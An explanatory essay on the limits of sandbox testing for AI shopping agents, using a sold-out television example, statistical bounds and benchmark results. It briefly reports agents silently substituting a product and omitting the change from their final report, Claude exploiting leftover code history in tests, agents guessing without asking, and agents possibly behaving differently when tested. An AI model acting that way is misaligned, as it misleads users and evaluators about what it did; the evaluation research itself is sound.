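# What sandboxes and test harnesses can and cannot reveal about real-world agent behaviour

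## The parts of an agent test and of a live purchase

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. A chatbot asked about televisions only writes an answer, while an agent can also search a shop, compare the models, put one in the cart and pay for it. Companies already sell agents that do this. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" that lets an agent pay by American Express, Visa or Mastercard within limits the customer sets, according to Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*.

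Before release, developers test an agent in a sandbox, a closed copy or imitation of the systems it will use, where its actions have no outside effect. Software called a test harness sets up each run, connects the agent to its tools, records every step, and repeats and scores the runs. In deployment, real users use the agent on real systems. In July, the card network Visa (2026) announced that agents had bought goods for cardholders from independent merchants across Europe, and distinguished these purchases from earlier tests at "controlled storefronts".

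Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a television for under $600, with 30-day returns. The agent picks a $580 model but finds at checkout that it has sold out. A similar model costs $620. The agent could buy the more expensive one, ask the user, try another shop or give up. A sandbox can show which of these the agent chooses over a hundred runs. Whether the user would accept that choice is a separate question that needs different evidence, because nobody in a sandbox has real money at stake.

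### Why one answer is not enough

Early tests of language models were simple. They gave the model a prompt and used grading logic to mark its response. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains why agents need more complex tests. An agent changes things as it works and then acts on what it has changed, so an early mistake spreads to later steps. If the agent misreads the returns page at its third step, it can carry out every later step correctly and still buy the user a television that cannot be returned.

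Testers examine the trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's inputs, messages and actions during one run, in order. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives sample code for such a record. For every tool call, the code stores the time, the tool, the inputs, the result, the duration and whether the call returned an error.

The agent's closing message is weak evidence by comparison. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the test depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) traces many failures to the steps of a run rather than its output, and notes that developers who read records of those steps while debugging rarely turn what they find into automatic checks. Checking the database isn't always enough either. If a run ends with the $620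 television in the cart, the cart looks the same whether or not the agent asked first, and only the trajectory shows which happened.

### One sandbox run, from start to reset

*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) describes an imitation shop that shows the whole sequence. Each run starts from a fixed state, with 10,000 products in 19 categories and an empty cart. A whole number, the seed, determines the rest: the customer, the difficulty of the task, and the products in the hidden target cart that the agent must end up with.

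Other developers put more work into the shop itself. *ShopGym* (2026) describes a method in which AI coding agents browse live shops and write an anonymised design specification, which other coding agents then use to build a working imitation. The shop in *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) has a working checkout and order system, but its accounts, addresses and payment details are fictitious.

The next part is the instruction. A test can give the agent the whole request at once, but people seldom shop that way. In one scenario from a benchmark that Visa (2026) released in November, a customer who wants a television mentions a membership with a supplier and a brand that a relative recommended. The agent has to draw out the budget, the video format and the wish to play games. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde fix in advance when the customer will first mention each item. Otherwise, a grader might fault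 the agent at turn 2 for missing something the customer doesn't mention until turn 9.

The agent acts through tool calls, which are short structured messages that name a tool and supply its inputs. The imitation service replies in the same format. One task in *ComplexMCP* (2026) was to buy 10 kg of seedless grapes. The agent searched for "seedless grapes" and then for "grapes", and received an empty list each time. It could not tell from these replies whether the shop had no grapes or listed them under another name.

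In a test, the agent's messages to the customer are answered by a user simulator, a language model that plays the customer. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde used Claude Sonnet 4.5. On each turn, the simulator produces a short rationale, a frustration rating, the customer's next message, a decision on whether to end the conversation, and a list of the tool calls the agent should make next. It can see the target cart and the shop's replies to the agent, but the customer may not quote prices, stock counts or product codes from those replies, so the agent still has to find the products itself. As frustration rises, the customer's messages get shorter and the customer gives up sooner.

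*ShopSimulator* (2026), a Chinese shopping sandbox, also gives its simulated shoppers demographic profiles, long-term preferences and purchase histories. These details make the conversation more lifelike, but no one's money is at risk when a simulated customer agrees to buy the $620 television.

The run stops when the cart is complete, the turns run out, the customer gives up or something breaks. The final state is what the shop's records contain at that point. A grader, which may be a rule, a program or a model, decides whether the run succeeded. Anthropic recommends fixed rules where they are enough, a language model where grading needs judgement, and people to check the model's grades.

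The strictest measure in Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's shop is exact-cart success, which requires the cart to contain the target items in the target quantities and nothing else. Two softer measures are precision, the share of units in the cart that match the target, and recall, the share of the units the customer wanted that are in the cart. An agent that buys the right television plus an unwanted wall bracket has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1. An agent that swaps the chosen television for the $620 model scores 0 on both, whether or not the customer would have liked the substitute. As the shop is built, every item in a target cart is in stock, so a tester who wants the television to sell out has to add that event.

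Fixed rules can also penalise an agent unfairly for finding an unexpected answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, a result Anthropic judged better for the user than the expected one. That judgement may well be right, but the test had no real traveller who could confirm it.

After grading, the harness restores the starting state and runs the task again. The reset prevents one run from affecting the next. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the code history left by earlier runs. The harness repeats the task because the same agent can act differently each time. An agent that succeeds in 75% of runs will pass three in a row about 42% of the time (0.75³).

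Visa gave 22 models three attempts at each of 15 scenarios. Overall, 57.2% of attempts passed, but models passed all three attempts at a scenario only 34.2% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 57.2% chance of passing, models would have passed all three about 19% of the time. The higher actual rate suggests that some combinations of model and scenario nearly always pass and others rarely do, so the average is a poor guide to any one purchase. Visa's tests do not yet cover checkout, payment or order placement, and the television sells out during those steps.

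### Why developers use a closed copy

Mistakes in a sandbox are harmless. Roughly 230 of Visa's 990 runs failed but still ended in a purchase, which is 54% of the failed runs. Each time, the agent had either bought something that did not fit or never found out everything the customer needed. With live cards, people would have had to sort out those purchases.

A sandbox also lets developers repeat a situation exactly. On a live site, the price, the stock and the page can change between runs. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a live purchase fails, the cause may be the agent's own limits, or the site may have blocked the agent or left out a term it needed. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a test workbench that separates the agent's part in a result from the tools' part. It records every tool reply during a clean run,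 then replays the run with one reply altered, so that a difference in the agent's behaviour points to that alteration. When Mazumder and Lia reran 36 of their 120 scenarios, every pass or fail result was the same.

The altered reply can be a fault that rarely occurs in ordinary use. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) lists several such faults that a tester can inject at a chosen rate, including timeouts, dropped connections, truncated replies, out-of-date data and empty results. This lets a developer make the television sell out at checkout in every run instead of waiting for it to happen.

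*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) separates loud faults that an agent can read, such as a "sold out" message, from quiet faults that it must infer, such as a stock page that still lists the television an hour after the last one sold. Agents miss quiet faults more often. Mazumder and Lia asked five agents for the current population of India and replaced the tool's 2024 figure, about 1.43 billion, with the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion. The tool's reply still included the year, but three of the five agents presented the old number as current.

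Events staged in a test do not always take effect. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the two faults that depended on one particular tool took effect in only 71% and 74% of the runs meant to contain them, because a fault in a tool does nothing if the agent never calls it. More broadly, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) argue in *AI Sandboxes* that a sandbox cannot support claims about deployment outside the conditions its builders modelled and measured. The television sells out in the sandbox because somebody wrote that event into the test, but much else can change in a real shop.

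### What can change during a live purchase

A live transaction is a purchase, booking or order in progress that binds a real person and moves real money or goods. A mid-transaction change occurs when the item, price, seller, delivery or terms change after the user gives the instruction and before the order is final.

| What changes | In the television order |
|---|---|
| Item | The chosen model has sold out; a similar one is available |
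| Price | The total goes from $580 to $620 |
| Seller | Only an outside seller on the same site still has the chosen model |
| Delivery | The set will arrive in three weeks, not in two days |
| Terms | The buyer has 14 days to return it, not 30 |

One event can involve several of these changes. With the $620 television, both the item and the price change, and the returns policy may change too if another company sells it. A user might accept a different model but refuse to go even a dollar over budget.

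Sometimes a change comes to light late because the shop never stated the term. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe an agent booking three nights at a resort on a fixed budget. The page gave a nightly rate, mentioned a mandatory charge that the rate included, and left out tax. The agent read the whole page and still could not tell whether the stay fitted the budget. Of 330 merchants with online stores, only 18 published enough on their pages to determine the full total. Unstated tax could also break the television user's "under $600" limit, because a 4% sales tax would take a $580 set past it without any change in the shop's price.

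A silent substitution is a change that the agent makes mid-transaction without telling the user. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate mobile phones, records one. The agent was reordering a drinks tumbler and had correctly worked out that the user's was cream, but Rose Quartz was selected on the product page. The agent noted that cream might be out of stock, tapped "Buy Now" to see what would happen, and ordered the tumbler in Rose Quartz. Its final message reported the reorder but didn't mention the colour.

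### Four senses of acceptance

Acceptance means the user's agreement to a change, which can come before, during or after the purchase. Users may authorise the change in advance ("if it has sold out, get something similar") or approve it when asked, by saying yes to the $620 model at checkout. They may also accept it afterwards by keeping the television when they could have returned it, or by continuing to use the agent for later purchases.

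Two of these senses can apply to the same order. *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky keys and coloured lighting, and has said that a version without the lighting will do if necessary. The first choice is out of stock, so the agent names the fallback and its price, $269.16, and asks whether to proceed. The user says yes, having already authorised the change beforehand, and so has both authorised and approved it.

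A user's permission does not always settle whether a purchase matches the request. Suppose the television user had said that something similar would be fine. That authorises a different item, but it is far from clear that it lifts the $600 limit. A $650 payment limit on the user's card would let the $620 purchase through, but it would not settle the matter either, because permission to spend up to a sum does not mean the user wants a more expensive television. Similarly, payment mandates are signed digital records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy, but according to de Valois-Franklin and colleagues, they do not show that the signed cart matched the person's request.

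A user might approve a substitution during a meeting, find a week later that the new set handles games badly, and return it. Users may also keep a purchase they never approved. If the agent buys the $620 model without telling the user, the user may discover this only on delivery, and may keep the television because returning it is a nuisance. Pricing research gives some reason to expect this. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues cite field experiments in which buyers who had chosen based on a low base price tended to keep to their choice after the full price appeared. A low return rate would therefore be poor evidence that users are content with substitutions.

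Continued use is even less closely tied to any particular change to an order. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reported that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026, and that its head of economic research said consumers who use the technology "seem to be coming back". Some of those customers may never have had an order changed. Others may have disliked a substitution but stayed because the agent saves them time. Conversely, a user who keeps the $620 television may never let the agent buy anything again.

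A sandbox can imitate only some of this. A test can include advance authorisation in the task, as *iPrefBench* does with a grocery order whose hidden notes name grilled chicken strips as an acceptable replacement for an out-of-stock dish. A user simulator can supply an approval. But Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's runs end at the cart, so nothing is delivered for a customer to keep or send back. Anthropic lists retention, the share of users who keep using a product, among the outcomes of A/B tests. In these tests, a company gives different versions of an agent to different groups of real users and compares what they do.

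## Why test results do not by themselves carry over to live users

Whether an agent's sandbox results hold for real customers is a question of external validity, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes as whether a causal relationship holds across different persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. A sandbox purchase differs from a real one in three of these four respects, because a language model replaces the customer, a copy replaces the shop, and a typed "yes" replaces a payment. The paper advises readers to treat any one study as evidence about one configuration.

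Some of the evidence still carries over. Splitting the live rate into its parts shows which.

### Three quantities behind one rate

Let R be the share of live orders that contain a change the user accepts. Let c stand for the circumstances of an order, including who the user is, what they asked for and whether the item sells out. Let k stand for the kind of change, such as a more expensive model or a later delivery, with any combination of changes counting as a kind of its own. Then

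R = Σ m(c) × f(k | c) × a(c, k)

where Σ means adding up the product over every pairing of circumstances and change, and

- m(c), the live mix, is the share of live orders placed in circumstances c;
- f(k | c), the change frequency, is the probability that the agent makes change k in those circumstances;
- a(c, k), the acceptance probability, is the probability that a user in those circumstances accepts change k when the purchase is real.

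Replacing a(c, k) with 1 − a(c, k) gives the share of live orders with an unwanted change, meaning one the user would reject on learning of it. An evaluator must first choose one of the four senses of acceptance, because the acceptance probability depends on which sense is used.

A test harness is good at measuring how often the agent swaps the television, and more runs make the measurement more precise. The result carries over to live users only if the sandbox resembles the live shop in whatever influences the agent, including small details. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that minor adjustments to the prompt, the surrounding software or the token budget (a cap on how much text the model may process) can flip a benchmark result. An agent that asks before buying will also make more substitutions in the test if the simulated customer says yes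 more readily than real customers would. The agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

Test designers often deliberately depart from the live mix by staging stock-outs that may be rare in the live shop. Suppose the item sells out in 500 of 1,000 test orders, and the agent makes a change in 20% of those orders and 4% of the rest, for a total of 100 + 20 = 120 changed orders. If only 5% of live orders run into a stock-out, the developer can reweight the two test rates: 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 4% = 4.8%, or 48 changed orders per 1,000 instead of 120. This requires the live stock-out rate but no new test runs. Reweighting can't account for circumstances that the test left out, because there is no test rate for them.

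A harness cannot measure the acceptance probability at all, because no "yes" that it records commits anyone to a real purchase.

### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when results from one population license a conclusion about another. Researchers, they remark, prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", so they set out to write the assumptions down. In their main example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment separately for each age group. Someone then wants to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. The formula for carrying the result across is

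P′(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P′(z)

P refers to Los Angeles and P′ to New York. The outcome is y, the age group is z, and do(x) means the experimenters set the treatment to x instead of letting people choose it. The formula weights the trial result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population. The stock-out calculation above has the same form.

Reweighting the Los Angeles results by age works only if people of the same age respond alike in both cities. Pearl and Bareinboim show that assumption in a "selection diagram", a drawing of causes and effects in which a square marks each mechanism that may differ between the two populations. Reweighting corrects for a square pointing at age. A square pointing directly at the outcome means that the same treatment may work differently on people of the same age in the two cities. In the simplest diagram of that type, where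 no hidden factor influences both treatment and outcome, the answer for New York is the outcome rate among New Yorkers who took the treatment, and the calculation does not use the Los Angeles trial.

In the same diagram for a shopping agent, one square would point at the mix of orders and another at acceptance, since acceptance comes from a simulator in the sandbox and from a paying customer in the live shop. Reweighting can correct for the mix of orders, but data on acceptance has to come from live customers. Hiring real people to play the customers would not remove the acceptance square, because what people say about a pretend purchase can differ from what they do with a real one.

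Reweighting can also use the wrong variable. In a variant of the example, the trial records language skills but not age. The Los Angeles result applies to New York without adjustment if New Yorkers merely acquire those skills younger, but it needs adjusting if the difference in skills reflects a real difference in age. The recorded data can look the same in both cases. Similarly, a developer who matches test orders to live ones by basket size may be matching on a stand-in for income.

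Using a simulator's approval to predict how live users will respond treats that approval as a surrogate, much as doctors use cholesterol to predict heart disease. Pearl and Bareinboim's formula for surrogates needs data from a study that measured both the surrogate and the final outcome, but a sandbox supplies only the surrogate. They add that once a marker is officially recognised, drug makers look for ways to change it directly, and researchers then have to reassess the drug's effect. Developers who tune an agent to win a simulator's approval are in a similar position.

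*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of correction to AI evaluation. The method starts with human ratings of a system's answers, from people who may be younger or better educated than its eventual users. It adds ratings from a language model that imitates people of given backgrounds, and reweights the human ratings to match the deployment population. The estimate is valid if either the reweighting or the model that predicts human ratings is good enough. The imitated ratings alone did not give valid confidence intervals. The method also assumes "no concept drift", meaning that people with the same characteristics judge the same content alike in the test and in deployment. That may be reasonable when people rate how helpful a chatbot's answer is. For purchases, it requires assuming that people judge the same way whether or not they are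 spending real money, which is the assumption in question.

### One set of test results, two possible worlds

In *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, Mansouri and Arai (2026) offer a formal test of whether evidence is enough for a decision. Suppose a benchmark yields evidence E, and D is the action to be chosen, such as releasing the agent or holding it back. The evidence is enough only if D = φ(E), where φ is a rule that determines the right action from the evidence alone. No such rule exists if there are two possible worlds where the evidence is the same but the right actions differ.

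For the television agent, one such pair is a world where every user whose set has sold out is glad to get the $620 model and a world where every one of them is annoyed. The sandbox involves no users, so the trajectories, the grades and the simulator's answers are the same in both worlds. Yet the developer should allow the substitution only in the first.

Better scoring cannot help, because an average over several graders or a confidence score computed from the logs is a function of E and so comes out the same in both worlds. Accuracy on the benchmark does not solve the problem either. In a synthetic experiment, Mansouri and Arai set the benchmark error to zero and varied how strongly the deployment outcome depended on something unmeasured. At the strongest dependence, the evidence settled the decision for only 45.4% of candidates. They also grouped chemical compounds from a public toxicology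 dataset by their results on seven tests. In 97.9% of the groups, compounds with identical results on those tests differed on an eighth, the one that mattered for the decision.

Outside knowledge can settle cases that rescoring cannot. In another synthetic experiment, the benchmark evidence alone settled 16.1% of cases, and adding a valid rule that linked the measured quantity to the hidden one raised this to 97.0%. In shopping, a user's firm price limit can serve as such a rule, though how many cases it settles depends on how many changes involve the price.

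### How wide the uncertainty is

The economist Charles Manski began developing a method in 1989 for working out how much missing outcomes leave open. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains it with the law of total probability:

P(y) = P(y | seen) × P(seen) + P(y | unseen) × P(unseen)

The data give every term on the right except P(y | unseen), the probability of the outcome among the cases nobody observed. Without further assumptions, it could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 gives the lowest possible value of P(y), and setting it to 1 gives the highest. These two values differ by P(unseen), the share of cases with no observed outcome.

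Take an invented example. An agent completes 1,000 test orders and makes a change in 120 of them. The user simulator accepts 90% of the changes, or 108. To isolate the question of acceptance, suppose that the sandbox is realistic and that the test orders have the same mix as live ones, so 1,000 live orders would also contain 120 changes. The 880 unchanged orders cannot contain an unwanted change. For the other 120, nobody has observed a real decision. The share of orders with an unwanted change is therefore

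0 × 0.88 + q × 0.12

where q is the unknown proportion of changes that live users would reject. If q is 0, there are no unwanted changes. If q is 1, there are 120 per 1,000 orders.

Assuming that paying customers behave like the simulator, q is 0.1 and the number of unwanted changes is 12. Without that assumption, the number could be any whole number up to 120. Manski calls extrapolating from assumptions that nobody can defend "wishful extrapolation".

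More test runs would not help much. The 95% confidence interval for the number of changes per 1,000 orders is about 100 to 140 with 1,000 test orders and about 118 to 122 with 100,000. The larger sample makes the top of the range more precise, but the bottom stays at 0. Manski therefore distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from problems of identification, which remain however large the sample because the data lack the needed information.

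A test that gives only a range is still informative. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, warns against assuming that data are worthless unless they determine a quantity exactly. On the assumptions above, the test rules out 200 unwanted changes per 1,000 orders. If the agent had made only three changes in 1,000 orders, the same reasoning would give a range of 0 to 3, before accounting for sampling error, and a developer might reasonably decide that this was narrow enough.

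### What a hard limit adds

Suppose 30 of the 120 changes took the total above a price that users had called an absolute limit. Those 30 count as unwanted, which raises the bottom of the range. Suppose also that users had clearly authorised another 40 changes in advance. Those count as accepted, which lowers the top of the range.

| What the developer knows or assumes | Unwanted changes per 1,000 live orders |
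|---|---|
| Nothing about acceptance | 0 to 120 |
| 30 changes break a hard price limit | 30 to 120 |
| 30 break the limit, and users authorised 40 others | 30 to 80 |
| Software blocks the 30, and users authorised 40 others | 0 to 50 |
| Live users accept at the simulator's rate | 12 |

The simulator rejected only 12 changes, so it must have accepted at least 18 of the 30 that broke an absolute limit. Either the limit was less strict than its wording suggested, or the simulator accepts changes too readily.

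The limit may well have been softer. Someone who said "under $600" might happily pay $620 if asked, in which case the agent had no authority to make the change but the user did not mind it. The lower figure of 30 holds only for limits that users really mean. A price limit also has no bearing on a change of colour or a shorter returns period. The row with the blocking software needs a fresh set of runs, because an agent that cannot exceed the limit may make some other change instead, and only new runs would show this.

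Bounds on the number of unwanted changes can sometimes show which of two agents is better, even if we don't know how good either is. Suppose a rival agent makes 20 changes per 1,000 orders, none of them above the limit, so between 0 and 20 are unwanted. If the other agent's range is 0 to 120, we can't tell which is better, because users might welcome all 120 of its changes and resent all 20 of the rival's. If the other agent's range is 30 to 120, the rival makes fewer unwanted changes whatever users think.

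Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, apply the same logic to published agent benchmarks, where the uncertainty comes from different ways of computing the score. One case is AgentDojo, which measures how often attackers hijack an agent. Attacks succeed less often against Gemini 2.0 than against GPT-4o-mini under one documented way of counting (20.8% versus 27.2%), but more often under another applied to the same outcomes (32.0% versus 19.7%). Claude 3.5 ranks safest under both. Qin and Tong could make this kind of comparison for only 14 of the 124 evaluations they examined, because the other 110 lacked some of the evidence needed to reconstruct the original claim.

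### Calibrating the simulator on live data

A developer might reply that real decisions can calibrate the simulator. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which researchers collect decisions from a modest number of people, have the model predict those same decisions, and measure its error. They then correct its predictions for a much larger set of cases by that amount. In a hypothetical example, real users accept 70 of 100 live changes, while the simulator predicts 90 acceptances for the same 100. If it predicts 88% acceptance across 10,000 further cases, the corrected estimate is 88% − (90% − 70%) = 68%.

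The correction removes the bias of even a poor simulator if there are enough real decisions and the two sets of cases come from the same population, but a poor simulator adds little precision. The gains so far have been modest. In one study that Hullman and colleagues cite, researchers added 100,000 model-predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. This improved precision by no more than 1,275 extra human decisions would have, or about 13% more data. Hullman and colleagues wonder whether researchers with enough human data to estimate the bias would be just as happy using that data alone.

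The correction is needed even when a model's outputs usually match people's. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels from a language model were 90% accurate, yet an analysis based on them had a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the model's errors are correlated with what is being studied. For example, a simulator might predict reactions to most changes correctly but underestimate how strongly users object to price rises, where a developer most needs accurate predictions.

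The reply is correct, and it gives developers a good reason to collect live decisions. But the corrected figure of 68% depends on data from 100 real customers. Without that data, the developer would have only the 88% figure and could not tell that it was 20 points too high. Similarly, a correction learned from televisions works for groceries only if the simulator errs by the same amount on both.

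### Learning from similar changes

Shops offered substitutes for sold-out goods long before agents existed, and their records of what customers accepted are surely relevant now. How relevant they are depends on an assumption of similarity, which a developer can state and use. In Manski's medical example, three clinicians have records with some outcomes missing, so each record gives only a range for the probability that a patient survives: 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If the true probability is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The same calculation would work for three shops' records of how often customers accepted a substitute television. If no value had fallen in all three ranges, the assumption of equal probabilities would have been false.

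Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. The assumption that customers of two similar shops respond alike to the same offer is fairly easy to believe. A stronger assumption is that a customer who learns from a delivery note that an agent picked a substitute responds like one who picked it from a list. This is harder to believe because the two cases differ in who made the choice and when the customer heard of it, and either difference could affect whether the customer accepts the substitute.

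Live records also have gaps. Suppose a company's agent makes 120 changes in 1,000 live orders. Users respond to 80 of the changes and say that 16 were unwanted, but they never respond to the other 40. The number of unwanted changes is therefore between 16 and 56. A common fix is to assume that the missing answers are "missing at random", which here means that silent users reject changes at the same rate as those who responded. This gives an estimate of 24. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. In this case, silent users may be content, or they may have decided that complaining is not worth the trouble. The range of 16 to 56 is still much narrower than the 0 to 120 that would be possible without any responses from real users.

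### What a sandbox can refute

Some sandbox results can be judged without knowing how real users would react. If the instruction was "do not spend more than $600 without asking me" and the agent pays $620 without asking, it has broken the instruction, even if some users would forgive it.

Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, find a similar asymmetry in another field. A digital twin is a computer model that predicts how a real system, such as a patient's body, will respond to an intervention. Without strong assumptions, no number of records can certify that a twin is correct, because each record shows what followed the treatment the patient received, not what would have followed another. Records can still prove a twin wrong. Cornish and colleagues use them to compute Manski-style bounds on the true average outcome, then check whether the twin's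 prediction falls outside those bounds. They applied this procedure to a human physiology simulator, using intensive care records.

The same check works on a user simulator. Suppose users clearly rejected 30 of 120 live changes and the company does not know what users thought of the rest. At most 90 of the 120, or 75%, can have been acceptable, so a simulator that accepts 90% of those changes accepts too many. If users had clearly rejected only five, the limit would have been about 96%, and the check would not have ruled out a simulator that accepted 90% or one that accepted 20%.

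A sandbox can establish some things about live use. A developer who sees the agent overspend in a test has found a real defect and can fix it before anyone loses money. A clean record is weaker evidence. If an agent never exceeds the spending limit in 1,000 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), and that bound applies only to the test conditions. Many changes an agent makes also break no explicit instruction, which makes them hard to grade. If a user asks for "something similar", the grader has little basis for judging whether a $590 set from another maker is acceptable.

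### Controlled and live evaluations as complements

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, trace much of the confusion about agent scores to evaluators who do not declare what they are comparing. They want evaluators to state two things in advance. The "candidate boundary" separates what is being tested from its surroundings, and the candidate may be a model in a shared harness or a complete agent with its own prompts, memory and tools. The "condition policy" fixes everything outside that boundary or varies it according to a plan.

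Zhu and colleagues give the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same harness, the difference is evidence about the models under that harness. If each ran inside an agent built around it, the difference is evidence about the two agents, and the better model may have the lower score. Running either candidate under a planned range of conditions tests its robustness. Zhu and colleagues compare the same-harness test to a wind tunnel, where engineers expose two wing shapes to the same airflow. The measurements are valid for that airflow but don't guarantee how the wings will perform in untested conditions.

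Zhu and colleagues also respond to the criticism that sandboxes are unrealistic. They argue that a fair comparison requires candidates to face the same specification and outside conditions, but doesn't require every run to unfold identically. A copy can be both realistic and repeatable, they say, citing WebArena, a set of working websites that researchers host themselves. BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, replaces live search with a fixed collection of documents, so its results depend less on a search service that changes from week to week. Zhu and colleagues conclude that controlled and live evaluations provide complementary evidence and that neither can replace the other.

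This is a convincing defence of sandboxes for comparing agents. A fixed shop is better than a live one for finding out which of two agents swaps televisions more often, because in a live shop the two might meet different prices. But the defence concerns the realism of the environment, and even a perfect copy of a shop does not supply a paying customer, which in Zhu and colleagues' terms is a condition outside the candidate boundary. They acknowledge a related limit, that no finite set of variations establishes robustness in every deployment.

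Sandbox results can reduce the number of cases a live study needs to examine. In the invented example, the sandbox found 120 changes, and the price limit and the advance authorisations settled 70 of them. A live study can concentrate on the remaining 50. Mansouri and Arai tested a procedure of this type, which decides cases from existing evidence where it can and takes a new measurement for the others. On a public materials dataset, it cut wrong decisions from 20.3% to 0.128%. But the benchmark evidence settled only 2.46% of the cases, so nearly all the improvement came from new measurements.

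For a shopping agent, a new measurement can be as simple as asking the user at checkout. Whether to ask depends on the unknown rejection rate. For such decisions, Manski recommends "minimax regret", a rule that picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Say an unwanted television costs the user $50 in time and postage, and a question costs $10, perhaps because the last set may sell while the agent waits for an answer. A developer who trusts the simulator's 10% rejection rate expects buying without asking to lose $5, which is less than the cost of a question, so the agent should buy. But if the rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, asking could turn out at most $10 worse than buying, while buying could turn out $40 worse than asking, so under minimax regret the agent should ask.

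## Sandbox experiments: what they show about the agent

An agent can follow an instruction to ask at checkout only if it notices that something has changed or is missing. A sandbox can measure how often the agent notices. Researchers at Ohio State University and Apple built *iPrefBench*, published in October 2026, to test whether an agent can separate what it already knows about its user from what it still has to ask.

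### What to infer and what to ask

The sandbox imitates an iPhone with 26 apps, including a shop, a grocery service, a bank and a flight-booking app. The phone's fictional owner, Jordan Avery, has 3,051 past events stored in the apps, such as orders, transfers, messages and workouts. At the start of each task, the agent receives all these events as a dated list. It then views the phone through screenshots, acts by tapping, typing and swiping, and can ask Jordan a question at any point. Claude Sonnet 5 plays Jordan, with instructions to answer only what the agent asks.

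Each of the 130 tasks leaves out details that depend on the user. "Book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow" omits the restaurant's name, the time and the number of guests. The agent can infer the restaurant from past bookings, but it has to ask for the other two because the history doesn't give them. Human reviewers checked which details an agent could infer and which only Jordan could supply. Where possible, they set the hidden answer to something other than the app's pre-filled value, so an agent that accepts the default will usually be wrong. τ-bench, an earlier test with a simulated customer, gives the agent no such history, so it can't show whether the agent asked for something it could have looked up.

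A language model grades each run against two kinds of criteria. Action criteria cover the operation, such as whether a reservation exists. Personalisation criteria cover the details, such as whether it is for the right restaurant, time and number of people. A run succeeds only if it meets every criterion. People who graded 100 of the runs by hand agreed with the model on 97% of the overall results.

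Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven models tested. It met 91.6% of the action criteria and 69.4% of the personalisation criteria, but got everything right in only 47.7% of the tasks. Qwen 3.8-27B had the lowest success rate, 26.2%, but still met 77.5% of the action criteria. These agents can operate a phone well and still fail to do what the phone's owner wants in more than half of the tasks.

*iPrefBench* scores the agents' questions with two measures:

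Recall = needed details the agent asked for ÷ all needed details

Precision = needed details the agent asked for ÷ all requests it made

A "needed detail" is one that only the user can supply. The formulas resemble those for a shopping cart, but they count questions instead of goods. Suppose the agent handling the restaurant booking asks, "Which restaurant, and what time?" It needed to ask for the time, but it could have found the restaurant in the history, so only one of its two requests was necessary and its precision is 1/2. It never asked for the number of guests, the other needed detail, so its recall is also 1/2. If it asks for the time again, its precision falls to 1/3, because the repeated request adds nothing.

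Opus 5 had a recall of about 44%, and the other six models scored between 11% and 26%. Precision ranged from 60% to 77%, so even these infrequent questions were often unnecessary, though they were almost always specific and answerable.

Some agents got details right without asking about them. Kimi K3 asked for only 16% of the details it needed but met 39% of the criteria that depended on them. The two percentages average over tasks differently, but that can't explain so wide a gap, so Kimi K3 must have guessed some details correctly, without the user's approval.

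The researchers read every failed run by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.8-27B. In some, the agent never treated the missing detail as a choice. For example, one agent booked a round trip on whatever dates the app had filled in. In others, the agent saw the gap and guessed. When Jordan wanted a ride "with friends", the agent assumed there would be no more than four people, but the party was five. In its written reasoning, Qwen often considered whether to ask, then settled on a guess.

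As the researchers gave Qwen more of Jordan's history, its inferences improved, but its recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. An agent with years of a customer's orders may therefore be less likely to ask about an unusual purchase.

### When the preferred option is unavailable

Thirteen of the tasks resemble the example of the television that sells out. The designers mark the item Jordan would normally choose as out of stock, or remove a restaurant's free tables. The agent should notice, tell Jordan, and either take an alternative Jordan accepts or stop.

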